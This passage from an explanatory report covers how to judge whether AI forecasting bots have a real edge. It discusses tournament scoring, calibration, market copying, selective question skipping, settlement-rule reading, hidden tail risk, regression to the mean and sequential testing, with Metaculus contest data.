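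The lottery needs a very large number of questions. Suppose one of 274 bots has a Brier score 0.01 better than all the others, which is the gain from correcting a 10-point error. Its chance of winning each question's lottery would rise from 1/274 to 1.01/274, so over 300 questions it would win about once on average, as would each of the other bots. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, proved that with n forecasters the number of questions the lottery needs grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. By their formulas, about 1,500 questions are enough for an ordinary contest to pick a winner within 0.1 of the best of 100 honest forecasters, with a 5% risk of error. For the lottery, the figure is about 440,000. Both figures are upper limits, and real contests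 might need far fewer.

Frongillo and colleagues also designed a contest that needs only about log n questions, but it adds noise to the choice of winner and guarantees only that reports are close to honest. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has ever used either remedy. Their own method, which has no lottery, scores each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants, which is less noisy than a yes/no outcome. In two human contests, these scores predicted forecasters' later Brier scores better than earlier Brier scores did.

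That method is riskier for bots because it assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. Bots built on the same model share mistakes, so a bot that correctly disagreed with them could lose points. Srinivasan and colleagues also haven't proved that the method makes entrants honest. For now, an evaluator is better off ignoring the rank and using the average score with its confidence interval. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) uses simulations to show that, even if everyone is honest, the winner of a large contest is less likely than people expect to be one of the best forecasters.

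### Calibration without knowledge

A program that always answers with the historical frequency has near-perfect calibration and no resolution. Paleka and colleagues use the election of a pope as an example. With 100 cardinals, a forecast of 1% for each is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster's calibration looks worse, because 20% of the events given a 10% chance happened, but the average Brier score is better (lower), at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

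A forecaster can become well calibrated without even knowing the historical frequency. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomized method can become almost perfectly calibrated on any sequence of yes/no events, given enough of them. This holds even if an adversary who knows the method chooses each outcome, as long as the adversary can't see the random choice. A simple version, which Foster published later, uses its past results to choose the next forecast. If events given 40% have happened more than 40% of the time, and events given 50% less than 50% of the time, it picks randomly between 40% and 50%. Either choice tends to correct one of the errors.

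The randomness is essential because an adversary who could predict each forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise. The forecasts would then never be calibrated.

In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to a much wider class of tests. If a test has a fixed length, uses only one forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing can also pass it with high probability by randomizing their forecasts in the right way. Comparing forecasters avoids this problem. In 2008, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that checking which of two experts gave higher probabilities to what happened can identify an expert who knows the true probabilities, unless the two make nearly the same forecasts. This is a strong reason to judge a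 bot by comparing its score with a reference forecaster's on the same questions rather than by a calibration chart.

These theorems are a reason for caution about what a test can prove, but there seems to be no known case of a tournament bot using this kind of method. Such a method would work poorly in most tournaments because it requires each outcome before the next forecast is made, and many questions are open at once.

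Some bots rely heavily on historical frequencies. One developer in the spring 2026 survey started every forecast from a historical frequency and capped how far the language model could move it. This is sensible when the model has little relevant information. The evaluator can check whether the model contributed anything by comparing the bot's Brier score with that of the starting frequencies.

### Copying the crowd or the market

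Bots in a tournament can often look up other people's forecasts on similar questions. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that checked similar questions or markets tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.34), though this wasn't significant after correction either. One developer said these checks were one of the two most useful additions to their bot. Another developer added crowd forecasts along with several other features, and their bot fell from 20th place to about 63rd.

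Using a market price is good forecasting practice, and most contests allow it. It becomes a problem when a developer presents the market's accuracy as evidence of the bot's own skill. A bot that copies the price will match the market's Brier score, but a bot that has useful information and gives it too much weight might also match it.

A regression can separate the two:

outcome = a + b × market price + c × bot's forecast + noise,

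where the outcome is 1 or 0. The coefficient c shows whether the bot's forecast predicts outcomes after accounting for the price. Economists call this a test of forecast encompassing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the market price is 60% for every event in a large group, while the bot forecasts 70% for half of them and 50% for the rest. If 65% of the first half and 55% of the second half happen, the bot and the market get the same Brier score. But the bot's forecasts for the two halves differ by 20 points and the outcomes differ by 10, so c is 0.5. The bot adds information but overstates the difference between the halves by a factor of two. If 60% of each half had happened, c would be zero, and the bot's departures from the price would be noise.

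Detecting a c of 0.5 in this example with 80% power takes about 750 independent questions. It takes far more if the bot's forecasts always stay within a point or two of the price, and if the bot copies the price exactly, the regression cannot estimate c. The evaluator should therefore also report the typical gap between the bot's forecast and the price.

The evaluator must use the market price from the moment the bot made its forecast. If the evaluator uses an older price, a bot that copied the newer one will seem to add information. A bot could also copy the price on another exchange, so the evaluator should add that price to the regression if it was available. As in the earlier tests, the evaluator should cluster standard errors by groups of related questions.

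Hiding the crowd's forecast only partly prevents copying, because similar markets remain public. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market price and measuring how much the system improves on it, so that copying the price earns no credit.

### Choosing questions, times and entries

Skipping questions can raise an average score, as in the earlier example of the entrant who answered only 20 of 200. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots goodheart_labs and slopcasting placed 22nd and 24th, although ranking by average peer score would have put them in the top five. Metaculus gives an innocent explanation, that they forecast fewer questions because they joined late.

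Another bot in that tournament withheld its forecast on any yes/no question where it put the chance of Yes above 50%, because its developer had noticed that it was too inclined to say Yes. The developer later called this a mistake, because bots that answered those questions correctly earned points.

Metaculus' ranking by total score still gives a bot a reason to skip any question on which it expects to do worse than the field. To tell whether a bot chose which questions to skip or missed them because of a late start or technical failure, an evaluator can compare the field's average Brier score on the questions the bot answered with the average on those it skipped. The evaluator can also check whether the gaps are concentrated in particular subjects or price ranges, which suggests selection, or fall at the beginning of the record, as they would after a late start. The evaluator can then average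 the bot's margin over the reference across all the questions offered, counting each skipped question as zero.

Waiting has a similar effect because questions usually get easier as the settlement date approaches. If prices are accurate, copying a price of 50% a month before settlement gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, while copying a price of 90% the day before gives 0.09. Comparing each forecast with the price at the same moment removes this advantage. Metaculus limited it in 2025 by opening each bot question for only two hours and scoring the forecasts at the close.

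Entering more than one bot increases a developer's chance that one of them is lucky. In the ten-question contest, the gambling bot's developer could enter a second bot that always gives the opposite answer. One of the two would then finish alone in first place 34% of the time, twice as often as a single bot would. Opposite errors, shared code or nearly simultaneous submissions could reveal that the two bots are connected.

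No developer is known to have done this in an AI tournament. Developers also have good reasons to run several bots, and one in the spring survey regretted not running more than one to compare versions. The organizer can require each developer to name one main entry before the contest starts. Otherwise, the evaluator should count all of a developer's entries when correcting for the number of attempts.

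More than one forecaster can also use the same account. In 2025, Metaculus accidentally ran two of its in-house bots, based on o3-mini and o3-mini-high, through one account. It believes that most of the final forecasts came from o3-mini-high but couldn't confirm this. Determining which model earned the score would require logs from the bots themselves.

### Reading the settlement rules

A question's wording can matter more than the event. Suppose traders are betting on whether a minister will "leave office by June 30", and the rules count an announced resignation even if the minister stays until July. A trader who notices this can buy Yes from people who expect the minister to remain at work through June.

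In most documented cases from Metaculus' spring 2026 contest, bots lost points because they misunderstood the rules. One developer lost 90 peer-score points on a question because the bot didn't know Metaculus' convention of assuming that the event hasn't already happened. Another developer's worst loss, almost twice the next largest, came from not telling the bot that questions about what happens "before" a date cover only future events. A third said that being a top bot still mostly meant avoiding mistakes, including misreading settlement rules.

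People disagree about whether an advantage gained from a question's wording counts as skill. Some say it does, because the rules are part of the question and a forecaster who reads them carefully gives more accurate probabilities. A lawyer uses the same ability to estimate how a court will read a contract. Others say it doesn't, because most customers want to know about the event itself. Alexander complains that prediction markets' settlement criteria keep catching people out, and gives this as one reason AI forecasters are more convenient.

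Reading the rules carefully counts, under this report's definition, as skill at forecasting the question as written, but it may not help a ministry that wants to know whether its minister will still be at work in July. An evaluator can ask people who haven't seen the forecasts to mark questions where the rules and the ordinary meaning could give different answers, then rescore the bot without those questions. If its advantage disappears, the advantage came from the wording. Organizers can reduce the problem by clarifying the rules before a question opens and canceling questions that remain ambiguous.

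Wrongly settled questions create a smaller opportunity for exploitation. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5% in a set of questions settled with an AI search tool. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly at random and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecaster can improve its expected log score by keeping its forecasts between 3.8% and 96.2%. The gain is about 0.0008 per question. Developers also cap forecasts to protect against overconfidence, and the spring survey found no relationship between capping and performance.

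### Steady returns that hide a large loss

Trading records have their own version of the problem, because strategies such as buying 95-cent contracts look excellent until a rare large loss happens.

As an invented example, suppose a fund with no skill puts a fifth of its money each month into contracts on a single new event, at a fair price of 95 cents, and keeps the rest in cash that pays no interest. It gains 1.05% in a winning month and loses 20% in a losing one, so its expected return is zero. But it has a 54% chance of winning all twelve months in a year. It would then report a 13% annual return with no variation between months, so its Sharpe ratio would be infinite.

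In 2007, William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch showed that managers can raise the Sharpe ratio and other common measures without any information. One way is to sell options, which brings steady income at the risk of large losses. Another is to cut risk after a lucky start and increase it after an unlucky one, much as entrants do when they lead or trail in a forecasting contest. They proposed a measure designed to resist this:

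Θ = ln(average of [(1 + return)/(1 + cash return)]^(1 − ρ)) / [(1 − ρ) × Δt],

where Δt is the length of each period in years and ρ sets how heavily the measure penalizes risk. It treats each period separately, so a manager can't improve the expected result by reacting to past returns, and it penalizes a large loss far more than it rewards many small gains.

With ρ set to 3, the fund's long-run Θ is about −5% a year, worse than holding cash. A year with one loss gives −16%, but a year with none gives +13% because Θ is calculated only from the returns that occurred. The measure removes the benefit of manipulation on average, but a high Θ for a particular record may only mean that its large loss hasn't happened yet.

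Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young showed in 2010 that a fund manager with no skill can copy a record of beating cash by 10% a year for five years by making fairly priced bets that lose everything if they fail. Five such years multiply the money by 1.61 relative to cash, so the imitation succeeds with probability 1/1.61, or 62%. They also proved that no system of pay based only on past returns can separate skilled from unskilled managers, and that delaying bonuses or taking them back after losses doesn't solve the problem without information about the manager's positions.

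There seems to be no published case of an AI trader's developer using this method deliberately, but a developer who keeps the version with the highest Sharpe ratio could select for hidden risk without noticing. An evaluator can check for this risk by simulating the outcomes of the trader's positions at fair prices, as described earlier, and calculating how much the account would lose if the contracts most likely to fail together all failed.

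### Signs and deciding tests

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts far from the field in no consistent direction | Independent information, or variation between runs | Reruns on saved inputs, then scores on new questions |
| Forecasts become bolder when trailing or more cautious when leading | A new model, or different questions late in the contest | Dates of code changes, and reruns of the late questions on the earlier version |
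| Answers to related questions all assume one result | Real confidence in that result, or confusion about "if" questions | Scores over periods that depend on different events |
| Good calibration with little resolution | Questions that nobody could predict | Brier score against the historical frequency on the same questions |
| Forecasts close to the market price | The same public evidence | Regression of outcomes on both forecasts, using the price at the same moment |
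| High average score on few questions | Late entry or technical failures | The field's scores on answered and skipped questions, then the average margin over all questions offered |
| Forecasts made later than rivals' | Slow research | Score against the price at the time of each forecast |
| Several entries from one developer, with only the best announced | Comparison of versions | Correction that counts every entry |
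| Gains mostly on questions with unusual wording | Careful reading of the rules | Scores without the questions that independent readers marked |
| Steady returns with almost no losses | A real advantage in low-risk trades | Simulation of the actual positions at fair prices |

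## Confirming an edge on new questions

A forecaster that has passed all the earlier checks will probably still do worse on its next questions than on the ones that made it stand out. Top-ranked forecasters tend to be both skilled and lucky, and only the skill carries over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

### How much of a lead to expect next season

The size of the fall depends on how much forecasters differ in skill and how noisy their scores are. If both follow a bell curve, the best prediction of a forecaster's true lead over the field's average is the observed lead multiplied by

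weight = skill variance / (skill variance + error variance).

This adjustment is called shrinkage. Suppose bots' true skill has a standard deviation of 3 points, and a bot's score on a single question has a standard deviation of 60 points. Over 100 independent questions, the standard error of a bot's average is 60/√100 = 6 points, so the weight is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2. A bot that finished 12 points above the average can be expected to finish 2.4 points above it next season. If next season also has 100 questions, there is a 93% chance that the bot's lead will be smaller than 12 points. With 1,600 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points and the weight is 0.8, so a bot with the same lead can be expected to finish 9.6 points above the average next season.

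If the estimate of the skill variance is right, the prediction needs no further correction for picking the top bot out of many. It also applies to bots that score below average. A bot that finished 12 points below the average should recover to 2.4 points below, and a developer who rewrote it in between could easily credit the rewrite for the recovery.

An evaluator can estimate the skill variance as in the earlier calculation for 200 bots, or correlate the same systems' scores across two seasons. If the systems' skill stays constant and the seasons are equally long, the correlation equals the weight.

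The top ten bots in Metaculus' spring 2026 contest averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points. The standard deviation of those averages is 2.1, and their confidence intervals imply a typical standard error of 2.3. Luck alone could have produced the differences among the ten, so their order is a poor guide to who will lead next time. They may still differ in skill, because selecting the ten best compresses their scores and the bots share some of their luck. Their lead over the whole field should shrink much less than the gaps among them, since the field included many weak bots.

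### Designing the confirmation

To find out whether an edge is real, the evaluator should publish a plan before the new questions open (preregistration). The plan should specify the benchmark, the score, the number of questions and the main test. It should also explain how the evaluator will handle missed questions, canceled questions and a provider withdrawing the model halfway through. The developer freezes the system, including the model version, prompts, search sources and any final adjustment to the probabilities.

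Only the shortlisted bots take part. With five bots instead of 274, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.00018 to 0.01. The questions should concern new events, because a bot that got lucky on an event in the first season can benefit from the same luck on a follow-up question about it.

The number of questions should depend on the shrunken lead. In the invented example, detecting a 12-point lead with 80% power takes 196 questions, but detecting a 2.4-point lead takes 4,900. A test with 196 questions would detect the smaller lead only about 8% of the time, so failing it would be weak evidence against the bot. An evaluator who can't get 4,900 questions can instead state the smallest lead that would matter to the buyer and check whether the confidence interval rules out a lead that large.

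Metaculus (2026) reports a result that a new test didn't confirm. An automated search found a prompt for GPT-4.1 that beat the standard prompt when Metaculus scored both against the crowd's forecasts. Over about 350 questions in the live contest of fall 2025, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the standard one averaged 4.71. The following spring, the bot with the new prompt ranked 7th of Metaculus's 65 in-house bots, ahead of some with newer models, so its fall result may have been partly bad luck.

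Findings about bot design can also fail to replicate. Among prize winners in fall 2025, capping extreme forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with the score (p = 0.005), but the spring survey found no relationship. In a comparison of search services over three seasons, a different service came first each season.

### How well rankings persist

The best evidence from human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of its forecasters on 199 questions over two years. After the first 25 questions closed, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered an average of about 15 questions. The two groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart on the remaining questions, whereas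 the gap would have disappeared if the early differences had been luck.

Some of that gap may reflect working conditions rather than ability. The project had randomly assigned some people to teams and given some of them training. Both improved accuracy, and many people stayed in the same condition for both years.

The forecasters' scores had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88, which estimates the same ratio as the shrinkage weight. If each year had half the questions and skill stayed constant, the correlation between the two years should have been about 0.79. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports an actual correlation of 0.65. It may be lower because people's skill or effort changed, or because the two figures cover somewhat different groups.

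The project called the top 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters, and Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of them kept that status the next year. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% would. The actual rate was probably higher because the project moved superforecasters into elite teams, where they could share research. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, whose lead author is also Mellers, reports no regression to the mean two years in a row and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A bot developer who spends prize money on better research could likewise stay near the top after a lucky first win.

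The evidence for bots is more limited. Nostreambot finished 9th in fall 2025 and 11th in spring 2026. Panshul42 won the contest in the second quarter of 2025 but finished outside the top ten in spring 2026, although it ranked 8th among the bots on the 99 questions that professionals also answered. That spring, manticAI finished 4th and cassi 6th. When de Neufville wrote in August about the Summer Metaculus Cup, which is also open to people, manticAI was 5th and cassi was 4th. The leader at that point, laertes, had not been in the spring top ten. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

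These cases suggest some persistence, but people noticed these bots because they had done well. A correlation between scores in two successive seasons, across every bot that entered both, would be better evidence, but Metaculus doesn't appear to have published one.

### Checking results as they arrive

Tournament scores change with every settlement, so an evaluator may be tempted to stop as soon as a bot is ahead. An evaluator who runs an ordinary significance test at ten equally spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 19% chance of declaring the bot better or worse than the market when the two are equally good. With enough checks, that chance approaches 100%.

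An e-value avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the bot is no better than the reference. The same inequality that limits a trader's balance at fair prices then limits the chance that a running e-value ever reaches 20 to at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. Henzi and Ziegel construct e-values for differences in forecasting scores in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021).

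For the Brier score, a simple version uses the midpoint between the bot's forecast and the market's. The bot has the better expected score only if the true probability is on its side of that midpoint. The running e-value starts at 1. After each question, the evaluator multiplies it by the bot's probability for the actual outcome, divided by the midpoint probability for that outcome. If the true probability equals the midpoint, this factor averages 1. The forecasts in the table are invented.

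| Question | Bot | Market | Midpoint | Outcome | Factor | Running e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% | Yes | 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 30% | No | 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | 60% | No | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 80% | Yes | 0.90/0.80 = 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 30% | 50% | 40% | No | 0.70/0.60 = 1.17 | 1.29 |

The bot's forecast was closer to the outcome than the market's four times out of five, but an e-value of 1.29 is almost no evidence. If the market price were always 50% and the true probability were always the bot's forecast of 70%, the e-value would have an 80% chance of reaching 20 within about 200 independent questions. A one-sided test with a fixed number of questions would need about 130 for the same power. The e-value may require more questions, but the evaluator can check it after every settlement and often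 stop early.

This version can fail to detect an edge if the bot exaggerates. If the market's probability is 50%, the bot's is 90% and the true probability is 75%, the bot is more accurate than the market, but the e-value tends to shrink. Using a rule fixed in advance to move the bot's forecast closer to the midpoint in the calculation reduces the problem.

The multiplication also assumes that outcomes are unrelated or that each one is known before the next forecast. When several questions concern the same event, the evaluator can average their factors and multiply the running e-value by that average.

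Choe and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on other days could pass Henzi and Ziegel's test, because the test rejects only the claim that one forecaster is never better than the other. Their method estimates the average difference with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average up to that point with 95% probability. They compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds had the better average Brier score, which became clear only after about 10,000 games.

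A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval. With normally distributed differences of known variance, the simplest version is at best about 1.55 times as wide, so it needs roughly 2.4 times as many questions for the same precision. Choe and Ramdas' main results also require bounded scores. The Brier score is bounded, but the log score behind Metaculus' peer scores isn't, and capping it makes it improper.

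Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel offer similar tests for calibration in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021). None of these methods protects against a developer who restarts the count after a bad run, so the plan has to fix the starting date.

### Thousands of questions, fewer events

An AI system can answer 4,900 questions at once, which no human team could do. Metaculus found that the top 15 prize winners in fall 2025 spent about $1.40 per question. At that rate, the forecasts would cost around $7,000. The evaluator would then only have to wait for the questions to settle.

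But more questions about the same events add little information. Suppose a program writes 50 questions about each of 100 unrelated events, and the score differences on questions about the same event have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula given earlier, the 5,000 questions carry as much information as 196 independent ones. Doubling the number of questions per event would raise that to only 198, while doubling the number of events would raise it to 392.

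The plan should therefore set a minimum number of events as well as questions, and spread them across subjects, countries and settlement dates. Metaculus runs a fast contest, MiniBench, every two weeks, which gives developers quick feedback. But one unexpected event can affect multiple questions in the same round, so several rounds make a better test than one large round.

### When the model changes

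Metaculus estimates that leading models improve by about 0.9 peer-score points a month. If rivals upgraded at that rate, a frozen bot with a true lead of 2.4 points would lose it in less than three months, and Metaculus' main contests run for about four months. Freezing a system means the whole test covers one version, but the developer may be selling a different one by the time the result arrives. The evaluator has to decide whether to test the model, the procedure around it or the developer.

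To compare models, the evaluator gives each one the same prompt and search results. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) does this on a continuous leaderboard, separate from its contests for developers' bots. A high rank suggests that the model is a good base for a forecaster, but not that any particular company's product works.

An evaluator can test a procedure by comparing the full system with a plain bot that uses the same model. In fall 2025, the top five bots beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question, a gap Metaculus equates to about nine months of model progress. Those five were picked for their high scores, so the true advantage is probably smaller. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison when the model changes, because parts of the procedure may no longer help a better model.

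To test a developer, the evaluator judges a whole series of entries. The developer names one main entry each season and may change anything in it between seasons. Metaculus kept a simple procedure competitive by upgrading the model, until other developers' procedures improved. The best of its many in-house bots was a different one in each of five contests, placing 4th, 6th, 1st, 2nd and 10th, but none made the top ten in spring 2026.

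Some developers told Metaculus that newer models may not forecast better. Among the in-house bots in spring 2026, the one using the older o3 model averaged 8.5 points and the one using GPT-5.2 at its default setting averaged 6.5, a difference that could be noise. When a developer replaces a model, the evaluator can run the old and new versions side by side on the same questions. If the new version does about as well, the old record remains useful evidence. This comparison is impossible once the provider withdraws the old model, so it is best to start it as soon as the new one is available.

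### Long-term and conditional questions

Most of this evidence comes from questions that settle within months. Mellers and colleagues found that people who were good at one kind of question tended to be good at others, across regions, formats and durations. But their questions were open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less predictable five or more years ahead.

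*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes ways to find good forecasters when outcomes are years away. One is to score each forecast by its distance from the crowd's average. This is risky for bots, because a bot that copies the crowd gets a perfect score. A safer check is to record a bot's forecasts 300, 100 and 30 days before settlement and compare its lead over the reference at each point. If the lead disappears at 300 days, there is little reason to expect one at ten years. If it stays the same, that is encouraging but still not evidence about ten years.

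A record on ordinary questions also may not carry over to conditional ("if") questions, where AI systems did worse in the test mentioned earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and they expected gradual improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new benchmark.

Testing this directly takes many questions, because a conditional forecast settles only if its condition is met. If conditions are met a fifth of the time, a test that needs 784 settled questions has to start with about 3,920.

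Policymakers often want to know whether a policy would cause an outcome. This is harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in both.

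A forecaster with a good general record can also do poorly on a particular subject. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year, and AI solved one in November. One miss is weak evidence, and several misses about AI may share a single cause. But a buyer who wants forecasts of AI progress should ask for a separate record on that subject, with its own benchmark and enough unrelated events to test it.
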